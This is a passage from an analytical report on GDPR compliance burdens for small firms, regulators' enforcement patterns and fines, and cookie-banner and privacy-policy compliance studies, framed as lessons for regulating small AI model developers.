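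Most respondents thought the GDPR was clearly written, but they had trouble working out what its general requirements meant for their own systems. For instance, it requires organisations to take "appropriate" security measures. An executive at a Fortune 500 company liked the word because it makes a firm think about its own risks, but some small firms found this kind of language unclear.

Another obstacle was finding the data. A firm can't protect or delete a customer's address unless it knows every mailbox, spreadsheet and outside service that holds a copy. Large companies could afford to map where their data was kept, but most small ones found this very hard. Small firms also had to rely on short workshops, while large companies trained most or all of their staff.

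The most useful help came from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office. Smaller British firms relied heavily on its guidance, and one executive had phoned the office about three times with questions. The firms' main complaint was that the guidance came late, in some cases shortly before the deadline. None of the twelve had worked successfully with a lawyer, and the lawyer who came to advise a security-testing company seemed to know less about the GDPR than its own staff. Several respondents also complained about self-declared experts, some with only a few days' training, who sold bad advice.

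Twelve interviews can't show how common these problems were. Only two respondents seem to have worked at small firms outside security and privacy, and both firms were technology companies. Sirur and colleagues found most of their respondents through their own professional circles, and a firm worried about its compliance had good reason to decline. An ordinary business like the tenancy firm was probably worse prepared than anyone in the sample. A 2018 British government survey, which Sirur and colleagues cite, found that only 38 percent of businesses were aware of the GDPR.

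Awareness and spending increased after the deadline. In 2019, the information site GDPR.eu surveyed 716 small firms in Britain, France, Ireland and Spain, and about half had spent between €1,000 and €50,000 on compliance. In its second review of the GDPR, published in July 2024, the European Commission reported that small firms welcomed templates and similar tools where data protection authorities offered them, but that in many other countries small firms still found the law complex and feared enforcement. The Commission asked the authorities to give small firms more practical support.

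Open-source software developers are closer to people who modify models, since many of them also publish their work without a company behind them. *An Exploratory Mixed-Methods Study on General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) Compliance* (2024) found that their main difficulties were managing and protecting users' data and interpreting vague requirements. One developer described central databases that many loosely connected applications rely on. Open-weight models raise a similar problem, because someone who trains a model on a person's data may not know which later models contain traces of it. The study also found that the open-source developers' attitude to complying with the law stayed about the same over time.

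### Why a fixed cost weighs more on a small firm

Some compliance costs grow with the business. A firm with more customers gets more requests for deletion and has more data to secure. Other costs are roughly fixed, such as reading the law, working out what it requires and writing the first privacy notice. If a firm has revenue R, fixed costs F and other compliance costs equal to a share v of its revenue, then compliance takes up this share of revenue:

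F / R + v

Suppose the fixed part of the compliance cost is €10,000. That is 5 percent of revenue for a firm with revenue of €200,000, and 0.01 percent for one with €100 million. At the turnover of about €300,000 assumed for the tenancy firm in the earlier table of fines, it would be 3.3 percent. If that firm's profit were €30,000, the cost would equal a third of its profit.

Large companies still spend far more in total, because their systems are more complicated. Jiménez Hernández quotes industry figures of about €1.7 million for a small or medium-sized organisation and over €70 million for a large one. The lower figure can't be typical, because if 20 million firms had each spent that much, the total would be €34 trillion, nearly twice the EU's annual GDP. Figures like these presumably come from companies big enough to have a privacy budget.

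A small firm that can't spread a fixed cost over more sales can accept a lower profit, drop the product, comply with only part of the law, or buy services from a bigger company that has already paid the cost. One person interviewed by Sirur and colleagues, from a large non-profit organisation, predicted that small firms would buy from big companies because they could be certain those companies had the money to comply. Economists have since looked for signs of several of these responses.

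### Profits and the price of data

The best-known estimates of the GDPR's effect on profits come from one research project, and they have changed a good deal. In *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance*, Chen, Frey and Presidente (2022) compared firms across 61 countries before and after 2018. As Frey and Presidente explain in *The GDPR effect*, they measured exposure to the law by the share of output that each industry in each country sold to the EU, then tested whether firms in more exposed industries did worse once the law applied. They had no figures for what each firm spent on compliance.

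On average, companies targeting the EU lost about 8 percent of their profits and 2 percent of their sales. Small technology companies lost almost twice the average percentage of profits, while the largest technology companies showed no significant effect, which is the pattern a fixed cost would produce.

Frey told Tech Monitor that profits had fallen much more than sales because most of the damage came from the costs of adjusting to the law. That doesn't quite follow, because fixed costs can produce the same pattern even if a firm spends nothing on compliance. A firm with sales of €100, costs of €50 that vary with sales, and fixed costs of €40, such as rent, makes a profit of €10. If its sales drop by 2.2 percent, it loses €2.20 of revenue and saves €1.10 of costs, so its profit falls by 11 percent, to €8.90.

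The published version, *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, avoids this problem. Frey and Presidente (2024) found that technology firms' profits fell by 2.1 percent but their sales did not fall, which makes higher costs a more convincing explanation. The two estimates are not fully comparable, because the 8 percent figure covers all sectors and the 2.1 percent figure covers only technology firms. Even so, the later estimate is much lower, which matters to anyone still quoting the 8 percent.

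Neither percentage can be applied directly to a very small firm, because an average over many larger companies can be small even when the cost to the smallest is severe. A 2.1 percent fall in the tenancy firm's €30,000 profit would be €630, which might pay for a few hours with a lawyer.

In the working paper *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, revised in February 2026, Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues studied firms' data use through seven years of cloud computing records rather than financial accounts. They used difference-in-differences, comparing the change among EU firms with the change among similar US firms over the same period. Relative to the US firms, EU firms cut data storage by 26 percent and data processing by 15 percent.

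To estimate the cost of these changes, they modeled firms as combining data and computation to produce goods and services. The two are strong complements, meaning that a firm can't easily replace one with more of the other. In the model, firms behaved as if the GDPR had made data 22 percent more expensive, but their total production costs rose by only 0.1 to 0.6 percent because most firms spend little on data.

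As a rough check, if data makes up about 0.5 to 3 percent of a firm's total costs, a 22 percent rise in the price of data adds 0.1 to 0.6 percent to those costs. If data makes up 20 percent, the same rise adds more than 4 percent. A start-up that fine-tunes models on customers' records may be closer to the second case than to the average firm. The method also likely misses much of the fixed cost that hurts small firms, because a one-off legal bill doesn't change how much data is worth storing and so has little effect on a firm's cloud use.

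### Apps, web vendors and start-ups

Profit figures leave out products that developers withdrew or never launched. Janssen and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the GDPR led to the exit of about a third of the available apps, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. In their model of the app market, the GDPR reduced both total app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run.

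This study is the most relevant one for model developers because the app market resembles Hugging Face. On both, anyone can upload their work, many uploaders are individuals or tiny firms, and few uploads find a large audience. If most of the apps that vanished had hardly any users, losing a third of the market did less harm than it might seem. Janssen and colleagues think the greater harm came from the new apps that were never released, because nobody can tell in advance which new apps will become popular.

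Their comparison is weaker than the one between EU and US cloud users because almost any app could have European users, so there was no clean group of unaffected apps. Google can also change its own rules and remove apps for other reasons, so it is harder to attribute every exit to the law.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked which vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used for advertising, visitor statistics and similar technology. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the websites' use of vendors fell by 15 percent for visitors from the EU. The websites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and market concentration, measured from vendors' market shares, rose by 17 percent. Google's and Facebook's shares grew the most.

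This fits the prediction that customers would move to big companies, although small firms suffered here because customers worried about their suppliers, rather than because of the firms' own compliance costs. A small vendor might have complied perfectly and still lost business because websites felt safer with Google. The same could happen to small model developers if companies decided that only models from well-known names were safe to use. But by the end of 2018, overall vendor use and concentration had returned to about where they started, though the effect persisted among advertising vendors.

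Investors also seem to have become more cautious. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared funding for young technology companies in the EU and the United States. After the law took effect, EU companies closed fewer deals and raised less money per deal relative to American ones. An early version of the study, from November 2018, estimated declines of 17.6 percent in the number of weekly deals and 39.6 percent in the average amount. That version had at most six months of data under the new law, and some investors may have been waiting to see how strict regulators would be.

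### Which losses should count?

The recovery among web vendors shows that a temporary shock can look lasting in a study that stops after a few months. Such a study can also miss slow effects, such as founders choosing another field. Demirer and colleagues' seven years of data are a better guide to lasting costs, but only for firms that use cloud services.

The estimates also leave out most of the benefit of privacy. If a firm deletes old records that a hacker would otherwise have stolen, the benefit doesn't appear in its sales. Some of the people Sirur and colleagues interviewed said that mapping their data had uncovered risky practices nobody had noticed. Part of the 26 percent fall in storage may have been data that firms had no good reason to keep. Cutting it was a cost or a nuisance to the firms, but reducing such data is one of the GDPR's aims.

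It is even harder to separate the cost of complying from the loss of business that depended on breaking the law. Suppose two apps disappear. A volunteer withdrew one of them, a bus timetable, because she couldn't understand the rules. The other sold its users' locations without consent, and its owner closed it because it could no longer make money that way. Janssen and colleagues would count both as exits, even though legislators wanted the second and the first is an unfortunate side effect.

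Any future count of models would have the same problem. If a new rule removed a third of the adapters on a hub, it would matter a great deal whether they were mostly drawing styles or mostly sexual deepfakes of real women. To find out, a regulator would need to record what is on the hub before the rule takes effect, because deleted files are hard to classify.

The interviews, the estimates for small technology companies and the withdrawn apps all suggest that the GDPR placed a heavier burden on small organisations, though each study has weaknesses. The size of that burden for a firm with four employees remains quite uncertain.

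### Less paperwork for firms with under 1,000 staff

The GDPR has always had one exemption based on size, but it helps few firms. Article 30 requires organisations to keep a record of how they use personal data, including the purpose, the kinds of data and the recipients. Organisations with fewer than 250 employees are exempt, unless their use of data is more than occasional, is likely to pose a risk or involves sensitive information. Almost any business with a payroll or a customer list uses personal data more than occasionally.

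A package of amendments called Omnibus IV would change this. The European Commission originally proposed a limit of 750 employees, according to BILL's summary of the proposal, *Amending certain Regulations as regards the extension of certain mitigating measures*. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states then raised it to 1,000 in their agreed text, which is in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus IV* (2026).

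| Version | Exempt below | When an organisation below the limit must still keep records |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR since 2018 | 250 employees | If its use of data is more than occasional, is likely to pose a risk or involves sensitive data |
| Commission's proposal | 750 employees | If a use is likely to pose a high risk |
| Agreed text | 1,000 employees | If a use is likely to pose a high risk, or is a core activity that requires a data protection officer |

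Under the agreed text, an organisation has to record only the activities that meet one of these conditions. Parliament approved the package in November 2026, and according to European Parliament Research's *Plenary round-up* (2026), it will take effect after the Council formally adopts it. Until then, the old exemption applies.

The tenancy firm will no longer need a record of its mailing list or its invoices, because the word "occasional" is gone. The new limit makes no difference to the firm, which always had far fewer than 250 employees.

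Fine-tuning on old correspondence is less clear-cut. The GDPR requires organisations to consider whether a use is likely to pose a high risk, particularly when it involves new technology. The firm wants to train a language model on letters that may mention illness, but it has only a few thousand of them and could remove the names first. It would have to assess the risk to find out whether it is exempt, which could easily take longer than writing the record. The simplest option is to write a page about the chatbot and skip the rest.

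The relief is also narrow. The basic duties of data protection stay in place, as the Czech news site První zprávy notes in *Evropská unie chce omezit byrokracii. Úlevy mají získat i větší podniky* (2026), and these duties take more thought than keeping the record.

A separate proposal, the Digital Omnibus, would make broader changes to other parts of the GDPR, but these are further away. It is different from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which is already in force. The member states settled their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, they want to keep the current definition of personal data and streamline the rules for AI training. They still have to negotiate with Parliament, so a small developer can't plan on the result.

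### Developers with no revenue and no company

Nearly all this evidence is about organisations that earn money, and many model developers don't. For the hobbyist, R is zero, so the cost of compliance can't be expressed as a share of revenue. She would have to pay a €10,000 bill from her savings, and ten hours of paperwork would take longer than making the adapter did. She also makes no profit that could appear in Frey and Presidente's data, has no investors to lose, and trains on her own computer instead of renting a cloud server. The volunteers among the app makers and open-source developers are the closest match, but the studies of them don't show how much someone without any income is prepared to spend on complying.

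The hobbyist has no company either, so a penalty would fall on her personally, whereas the owners of a limited company usually risk only what they put into it. Relief based on the number of employees is also an awkward fit for someone who isn't an enterprise or an organisation. And because she earns nothing from the adapter, she can delete it without losing any income. A modest duty might therefore drive away more hobbyists than the GDPR studies suggest. Or they might ignore it, because they upload under pseudonyms and don't expect anyone to find them.

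## Whom did data protection authorities pursue?

Eight years of GDPR enforcement offer evidence of how likely a regulator is to notice a small developer who ignores a law. The data protection authority in each EU country can investigate organisations, order them to change their practices, and fine them up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. No authority can investigate everyone, so most offenders don't face a case. Which ones do depends partly on the authority's deliberate choices and partly on how cases reach it.

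### How a case begins

Most cases start with a complaint. In the GDPR's first year, Austria's authority investigated more than 1,600 complaints and opened another 143 investigations on its own initiative, according to *GDPR at One*, a review by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. These investigations led to only 11 fines.

Complaints draw attention to organisations that deal with many people. If one customer in 100,000 complains each year, a company with five million customers will receive 50 complaints a year and a firm with 500 will receive one every 200 years, even if both treat personal data equally badly. Complaints also come from people who already have a quarrel. Complaints about a neighbour's security camera are so common that most of the officials in one EU study mentioned them.

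The second route is the duty to report data breaches. Authorities received an average of 443 breach notices a day in the year to January 2026, according to *Europe's GDPR cops dished out 1.2B in fines last year*, a news summary of a survey by law firm DLA Piper. These notices come from organisations that noticed the breach and knew they had to report it. A firm that keeps no logs may never find out that somebody copied its customer list.

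Authorities can also open inquiries themselves, usually into a sector or practice that worries them. Only these inquiries can reach a firm that has reported nothing and that nobody has complained about, but authorities cut them back first when they are short of staff.

### Complaints crowd out inquiries

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed 70 people at the data protection authorities of all 27 member states in 2022 and 2023. Most of those quoted in FRA's *GDPR in practice* (2024) said that complaints take up time staff would otherwise spend on their own inquiries, because the GDPR obliges authorities to handle every complaint, including trivial ones. One official pointed out that people can't complain about things online that they never see.

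In 2023, 20 authorities told the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) that they lacked money and 23 that they lacked staff. FRA collected examples of the consequences. In two countries, travel costs confined investigations to the capital. One authority had two IT experts, and at least eight authorities said that IT experts left for better-paid jobs in the private sector after training.

The agency did not check these statements, and officials have an interest in larger budgets. *5 years GDPR crisis* (2023), a report by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, put the authorities' combined budget at €327 million in 2022. According to Agence Europe's *GDPR poorly enforced against Big Tech says Irish association*, that was about double the 2016 figure, and the council concluded that a lack of resources did not explain the weak action against the largest companies.

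Both sides may be right. Complaints also rose, by 80 percent in two years at one authority in FRA's study. In 2025 they rose by at least 48 percent in 19 countries, according to the consultancy IntoTheMinds. The €327 million is only about €10 for each company in the countries concerned, and it must also pay for supervising public bodies. That is very little for regular checks on small firms, but a determined authority could still afford to pursue a few big ones.

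### How few cases end in a fine

The privacy group noyb, which itself brings many complaints, calculated from the EDPB's statistics that 1.3 percent of cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. In noyb's *Data Protection Day* (2025), national rates range from 0.03 percent in the Netherlands to 6.84 percent in Slovakia. The group contrasts Spain's 378 data protection fines in 2022 with the country's 3.7 million speeding tickets.

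Officials told FRA that a large majority of complaints were trivial or unfounded, and some others end in a settlement that gives the complainant what she wanted, so a low rate doesn't show that 98.7 percent of offenders escaped. The comparison with speeding is also unfair, because a camera can measure a car's speed, but a regulator has to judge whether a company had a good reason to keep someone's address. The differences between countries are harder to explain by weak complaints or settlements, since people in Slovakia probably don't have 200 times as many valid complaints as people in the Netherlands.

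### Large fines for a few, small fines for many

The EDPB's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists the fines that authorities in 30 countries issued in 2025. The averages below are the report's totals divided by the number of fines.

| Country | Fines in 2025 | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | 542 | €0.5 million | €865 |
| Germany | 499 | €48.1 million | €96,000 |
| Spain | 324 | €45.2 million | €140,000 |
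| Italy | 190 | €15.0 million | €79,000 |
| France | 84 | €486.9 million | €5.8 million |
| Ireland | 4 | €530.8 million | €133 million |
| Netherlands | 4 | €1.2 million | €301,000 |
| All 30 countries | 2,161 | €1,161 million | €537,000 |

The first four countries issued 72 percent of the fines, while Ireland and France accounted for 88 percent of the money. Most of that money came from fines against three companies. Ireland fined TikTok €530 million for sending Europeans' data to China. The news service MLex reported that France fined Google €325 million and the online retailer Shein's Irish subsidiary €150 million over cookies, the small files that websites use to track visitors.

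Most fines are small, but a few large ones raise the average. Germany's total includes €45 million from a single telecommunications company, and the other 497 fines average about €6,300. *A Critical Take on Privacy in a Datafied Society* (2023) reports that about 60 percent of the fines in a public database up to July 2023 were below €10,000. *The GDPR Enforcement Fines at Glance* (2020) found that most fines fell between roughly €400 and €163,000.

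Some cases are very small. A Bulgarian town, for example, paid €2,556 for keeping copies of the identity documents of seven people who had applied for access or parking passes. Technology giants received nine of the ten largest GDPR fines, according to TechRadar's *EU issued over €1.2bn in GDPR fines in 2025*. Daigle and Khan report in *The Changing Tides of Data Protection Regulation and Enforcement in Europe* that German, French and Irish regulators have also turned to large domestic firms and to sectors such as retail, telecoms and medical services.

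### What the fines data omit

The EDPB's table doesn't give the size of the organisations fined, or separate companies from public bodies and private individuals. A €2,000 fine may have gone to a corner shop or to a bank that answered one letter late, so nobody can work out a small firm's risk from the table.

Public databases also miss many fines. *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS* (2025), a study of payment-card security that uses the GDPR as a comparison, cites a count of 493 penalty cases across Europe in 2022. If Spain alone issued 378 that year, all the other countries together would have issued 115, which is hard to believe. One reason for the gaps is that not all authorities publicise their cases, so academic studies built on these databases describe the fines that authorities chose to publish.

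Many penalties also shrink or disappear later. Cumulative fines had reached about €7.1 billion by January 2026, of which Ireland had imposed €4.04 billion, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). But Privacy Laws & Business' *Are data protection fines effective?* quotes the Irish public broadcaster as reporting that companies had paid only about €20 million when Ireland's total had just passed €4 billion. In March 2026 a Luxembourg court annulled Amazon's €746 million fine because the regulator had not examined whether the company had acted intentionally or negligently.

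A count of fines leaves out milder measures, such as warnings, reprimands and orders to change a practice. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties counted 159 measures in EU-level cases up to late 2022, and 64 percent of them were reprimands. An order can matter more than the fine that comes with it. The court upheld nearly all of the Luxembourg regulator's findings against Amazon, and the regulator reports that Amazon had already changed its advertising practices to comply (CNPD, 2026).

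### What a fine is worth to a firm that expects none

A firm that thinks only about money compares the cost of complying, C, with the probability of a fine, p, times its size, F. It complies if

p × F > C

Suppose an authority fines 500 of the 200,000 firms in its country each year, and a typical fine is €20,000. A firm then has a 0.25 percent chance of being fined in a given year, and its expected penalty is €50 a year. If compliance costs €5,000 a year, the firm saves money on average by breaking the law. The fine would have to be €2 million for the expected penalty to equal the cost of compliance.

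The study of payment-card security lists about 31.6 million companies in 2021 in the European countries that apply the GDPR, with a few small gaps in the data. Even if each of the 2,161 fines in 2025 had gone to a different company, only about one company in 14,600 would have been fined. Slovakia fined many organisations lightly and the Netherlands fined four heavily, but averaged across all companies in each country, the fines came to about 79 cents per company in Slovakia and 59 cents in the Netherlands.

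The calculation assumes that all firms run the same risk of a fine, but a firm that breaks the law where customers can see it runs a much higher risk than one whose violation is keeping old records in a cupboard. Even so, at Spain's 2022 rate, a firm certain to draw a complaint would have had a 2.5 percent chance of a fine, which is an expected penalty of €500 if the fine is €20,000. The cost of compliance may also be mostly a one-off, while the risk returns every year. Over ten years, the €50 in the example becomes €500, still a tenth of the cost of compliance.

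Raising the fine doesn't solve the problem for small firms. A €2 million fine would bankrupt the tenancy firm, and the GDPR requires fines to be proportionate. If the most the firm could realistically pay were a year's profit of €30,000, its chance of being fined would have to be one in six for the expected fine to equal the €5,000 cost of compliance. The authority would then have to fine about 33,000 firms a year instead of 500.

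### Why firms comply anyway

Many small firms spent thousands of euros on the GDPR, though almost none would have spent anything if they had followed this arithmetic. Fear of the new law is one reason. Websites dropped outside vendors in the GDPR's first week, before any authority had fined anyone under it. They later returned to those vendors, which suggests that the fear may not have lasted, though other explanations are possible.

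Small developers also face pressure from their customers. The GDPR requires a company that hands personal data to a supplier to bind that supplier by contract, and the company can be liable if it fails to supervise the supplier. Of the €45 million that the German telecommunications company had to pay, €15 million was for failing to supervise partner agencies whose employees had faked contracts. Such a fine gives large companies good reason to question their small suppliers, who may lose the contract long before a regulator hears of them. People can also claim compensation in court, a risk that DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026) counts alongside regulators' penalties.

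Warnings take little effort and seem to work on firms that know a fine may follow. In 2021 the French authority gave about 40 companies until 6 September to make refusing cookies as easy as accepting them. About half had changed their websites by the time Newman (2021) published *Website owners face cookie-banner fines in France by year's end*. Between 2020 and 2022 the authority sent 94 formal notices about cookies and issued only eight fines, totalling €421 million, according to the law firm Freshfields.

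None of this produces full compliance. Digital Watch's *NOYB highlights access request failures* reports that noyb reviewed people's requests to see their own data and found that 83.5 percent had gone unanswered or received an inadequate answer. A privacy group's collection of requests is unlikely to be representative, but answering access requests is one of the GDPR's most basic duties.

These pressures also affect some people who modify models more than others. The tenancy firm has a reputation to protect and might one day want a contract with a city council. The hobbyist has no customers and uploads under a pseudonym, so she feels little pressure beyond her own wish to obey the law and perhaps a warning from the hub.

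### Do fines change the behaviour of others?

In noyb's survey of data protection professionals, 67.4 percent said a fine against their own company would push its managers towards compliance, and 61.5 percent said the same of fines against other organisations. If fines against others do work almost as well, they would be very efficient, since one case could influence thousands of firms. But these are opinions about what managers would do, and the respondents' advice carries more weight when managers worry about fines.

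Better evidence comes from Germany, where each state has its own authority and budget but all enforce the same rules. Gambato, Ganglmair and Krämer (2026), in *Effective Regulation and Firm Compliance*, collected 585,329 privacy policies that 75,683 German firms had published between 2014 and 2021. Nearly 62 percent of the firms had fewer than ten employees. The GDPR requires such policies to use clear and plain language, so the researchers scored each one with a standard formula for German texts:

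readability = 180 − average words per sentence − 58.5 × average syllables per word

A policy that averages 20 words per sentence and two syllables per word scores 43, which counts as difficult. Cutting those averages to 15 words and 1.8 syllables raises the score to about 60, a level suitable for a 13-year-old.

Ganglmair, Krämer and Gambato (2024), in *Regulatory Compliance With Limited Enforceability*, found that privacy policies became less readable on average after the GDPR took effect. But firms did better on readability in states with better-funded authorities and in industries that the British regulator had previously paid more attention to. Most of these firms had presumably never been fined, so they seem to have responded to the likelihood of scrutiny. The response was stronger among larger firms in concentrated industries, which suggests that the smallest firms are harder to influence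 this way.

The study measures budgets rather than fines, and a better-funded authority can also publish more guidance and answer more phone calls. Comparing countries before and after their first fine would be a more direct test. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) makes this comparison for web traffic but warns that the timing of the first fine may itself reflect an authority's capacity, the number of complaints or how well firms already complied. There is therefore fairly good evidence that a regulator's presence influences firms it never contacts, but the separate effect of fines remains uncertain.

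### The largest, a random few, or whoever attracts complaints

An authority with limited staff can concentrate on the biggest offenders. One successful case against a company like TikTok changes how it treats millions of people, which no number of cases against parking offices could do. But such cases are slow. Ireland's TikTok inquiry lasted from September 2021 to April 2025, and the company then appealed. Focusing on large companies may also lead small firms to conclude that the law isn't meant for them.

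Following complaints helps people who believe they have suffered harm, and the authority doesn't have to search for cases. Complaints can also reveal patterns. When they accumulated in several countries about the second-hand clothing site Vinted, the Dutch, French, Lithuanian and Polish authorities investigated together. But an authority that only follows complaints will spend much of its time on minor cases, such as disputes over garden cameras.

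Random checks are the only way to learn what share of firms break a rule. A random sample of 400 would estimate that share to within about five percentage points, even if there are many thousands of firms. Random checks also give every firm some chance of a visit, but staff spend most of their time on firms that have harmed nobody. An official at the Danish authority, which uses its case records to choose targets, suggested to FRA that authorities supervise "those who we never hear from", which would take less staff time than random checks.

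Authorities can check many organisations with less work by starting with questions instead of full investigations. In 2025, 32 authorities asked organisations how they handle deletion requests, and 764 organisations replied, from small firms to large companies and public bodies. Sending a short questionnaire to randomly chosen small organisations, followed by a warning, seems a better use of staff time than imposing a few fines to deter others. Complaints about serious harm should still come first, and the largest offenders need a separate team because otherwise one long case can occupy all the staff.

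### When nobody knows whom to complain about

National market surveillance authorities will supervise most small developers under the AI Act, and some countries have given part of this work to their data protection authorities. Before the Act passed, staff at data protection authorities told the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) that they expected new duties without new money. The Act requires governments to give the authorities that enforce it adequate staff and funding. The GDPR requires the same for data protection authorities, but most still reported shortages five years after it took effect. AI authorities will compete with them for the same scarce IT specialists.

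Investigating individuals is even harder. Some officials told FRA that when a person processes data at home, the authority needs consent or a court's permission to enter, and the person can destroy the evidence while the court decides. In such cases, authorities impose penalties more than a year late or not at all. They would face the same problem investigating a model on someone's gaming computer at home.

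The GDPR also depends on people knowing whom to complain about. Someone who receives unwanted advertising can usually see which company sent it. A tenant who loses her deposit after bad advice from a firm's chatbot can name the firm, though not the model behind the chatbot. But a woman who finds a fake nude of herself online typically doesn't know which adapter produced it, who made that adapter or which country's authority is responsible. She can ask the website to remove the image, but she may never file a complaint against the developer.

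## How did small firms get by without fully complying, and do model developers do the same?

A firm that expects no inspection may still want to look law-abiding, because customers can see its website. The most visible signs of GDPR compliance are the privacy policy, which explains how an organisation uses personal data, and the cookie banner, which asks visitors to accept tracking. An older EU directive requires consent for tracking cookies, and the GDPR defines what counts as consent. Because websites are public, researchers have checked the policies and banners on tens of thousands of them.

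Most of these studies sampled popular sites. They document the shortcuts well, but they reveal less about how many small firms took each one.

### Copying, blocking, outsourcing and doing nothing

*We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies* (Degeling, Utz and colleagues, 2018) followed 6,759 websites, the 500 most popular in each of the EU's then 28 member states, from January to October 2018. The share with a privacy policy rose from 79.6 to 84.5 percent by the end of May, just after the GDPR took effect. Half of the sites updated their policies in the few weeks before the deadline. The average policy was 68 percent longer than in March 2016, although the GDPR asks for concise ones. The amount of tracking hardly changed.

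Some sites had no policy of their own and linked to one from an unrelated company, such as Google. Degeling and colleagues did not report how many did this, or how many policies came from a template or an online generator. A generated policy can easily be wrong about the firm that uses it. One written for small advice businesses, for example, would probably cover the tenancy firm's emails and invoices but not its training of a chatbot on tenants' letters.

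Doing nothing was also common. At the end of May, 931 sites still had no policy, and more than 24 percent of popular sites in the Baltic states had none. Seventy-three sites had a cookie banner but no policy.

Some American newspapers, including the *Los Angeles Times*, blocked European readers when the GDPR took effect. Degeling and colleagues also found sites that blocked visitors based on location, but they grouped these with offline sites, so their data don't show how many there were. Many cookie banner programs allow a milder approach, showing the banner only to visitors from certain regions.

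Other firms relied on a bigger company to handle compliance. Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026) found in *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* that the share of websites using a specialised vendor's consent software rose from 11.6 percent in 2018 to 40.3 percent in 2024. By then, OneTrust, Cookiebot and Google had about 62 percent of this market, though Google's share may be overestimated because websites can use the same Google code for another purpose. Buying a banner doesn't transfer the legal duty to the vendor, and regulators usually act against the website's owner.

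### Bought banners, faulty settings

Many of the consent banners that firms bought broke the rules. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined 680 of the 10,000 most popular websites in the UK, all of which used a banner from one of five leading vendors. A banner passed if visitors had to actively agree, refusing everything was as easy as accepting everything, and no optional boxes were already ticked. Only 80 sites, or 11.8 percent, passed. Half had no button for refusing everything, and about a third treated actions such as scrolling, or simply visiting the site, as consent.

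Website owners have a reason to keep such settings, since more consent usually means more data for advertising. In an experiment with 40 people in the United States, Nouwens and colleagues found that removing the refusal button from the first screen raised the consent rate by 22 to 23 percentage points.

Four of the five vendors had at least one customer whose banner passed, so the software was not always the obstacle. But some vendors' set-up menus let customers choose implied consent for European visitors, which the law does not accept. Others had defaults that few customers changed. Degeling and colleagues looked at 24 websites whose banners listed advertising companies, and only two had shortened the standard list. The other 22 showed every company in the advertising industry's scheme, whether or not the website used it, probably because their owners never looked at the banner again after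 installing it.

Some violations are invisible to visitors. IAB Europe, an advertising trade association, had published a common format for banners to record a visitor's choice. Matte, Bielova and Santos (2019), in *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?*, searched 28,257 European websites, found 1,426 with banners in this format, and read what the banners had stored. On 141 sites, the banner recorded consent before the visitor had chosen anything. They tested 560 sites more thoroughly and found at least one suspected violation on 304 (54 percent). On 27, the banner recorded full consent after the visitor had refused.

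### Did banners improve?

Websites slowly began letting visitors refuse as well as accept in their consent banners. Dimova and colleagues used web archives to study 11,364 websites from 30 countries. Among the 2,479 sites that had a banner throughout, the share offering both options rose from 2.9 percent in September 2018 to 30.7 percent six years later. The method missed nearly half of the banners that a manual check found, so the upward trend is more reliable than the exact percentages.

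One of the two periods of fastest improvement was 2022. On the last day of 2021, the French authority had penalised Google and Meta for making refusal harder than acceptance, and Google later changed its banner across the EU. Across countries, refusal buttons were more common where the authority had published guidance on banners (a correlation of 0.62) and, less strongly, where it had brought more cases (0.42). Denmark had the best rate in 2024, 61 percent, with 15 cases and no recorded fines. Slovakia reached 43 percent with no cases, about the same rate as Spain, which had 74 cases. These figures suggest that small firms respond at least as well to clear instructions as to the risk of a case, though correlations across some two dozen countries can't establish causes.

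Direct warnings worked on some website owners. In May 2021, noyb challenged 500 websites that used OneTrust's banners, and by August, 42 percent had fixed the problems.

*Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance* (Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues, 2024) checked 97,000 websites popular in the EU. Of those that offered a way to refuse cookies, 65.4 percent probably collected data even after visitors refused. Amit Zac, one of the researchers, told the University of Amsterdam (2024) that popular websites made fewer obvious mistakes, such as having no banner, but did worse on hidden violations, such as ignoring refusals. He also said that some small companies lack the technical and legal knowledge to comply. His comparison is the best evidence here on how small sites differ from large ones, and it suggests that a small firm's typical violation is visible to anyone who visits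 the site.

### Symbolic compliance

Symbolic compliance means adopting the visible forms a law asks for without the practices they are meant to show. The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed the idea by studying how American employers responded to the civil rights laws of the 1960s, which banned discrimination but left it unclear what employers had to do. Many employers set up equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures, which personnel managers and lawyers promoted as legally required. In *Working Law* (2016), Edelman argued that judges came to accept these structures as evidence of fair treatment, often without checking whether they worked, and that employers had therefore helped decide what the law meant.

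The legal scholar Ari Waldman applied this argument to privacy in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020). Privacy laws also use vague terms, and companies respond with written policies, assessments and audit trails. Waldman argued that compliance staff and software vendors design these measures mainly to reduce the company's legal risk, and that the measures can replace real protection.

A refusal button that does nothing is an almost perfect example of symbolic compliance, and so is a banner on a site with no privacy policy. But Edelman mostly studied organisations with personnel departments that could design their own procedures. A four-person firm buys or copies its symbols, and may sincerely believe that this is compliance. Symbolic compliance by a small firm therefore isn't good evidence of bad faith.

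If a regulator checks only whether a cookie banner has a refusal button, some websites will add the button but keep tracking people who click it. A rule that only required developers to publish a model card would have the same weakness.

### The case for templates

Templates and shared tools may also be the only way very small organisations comply at all. A firm that can't afford a lawyer is likely to write a worse privacy policy than a good generator would produce. Small firms told the European Commission they welcomed templates from their data protection authorities.

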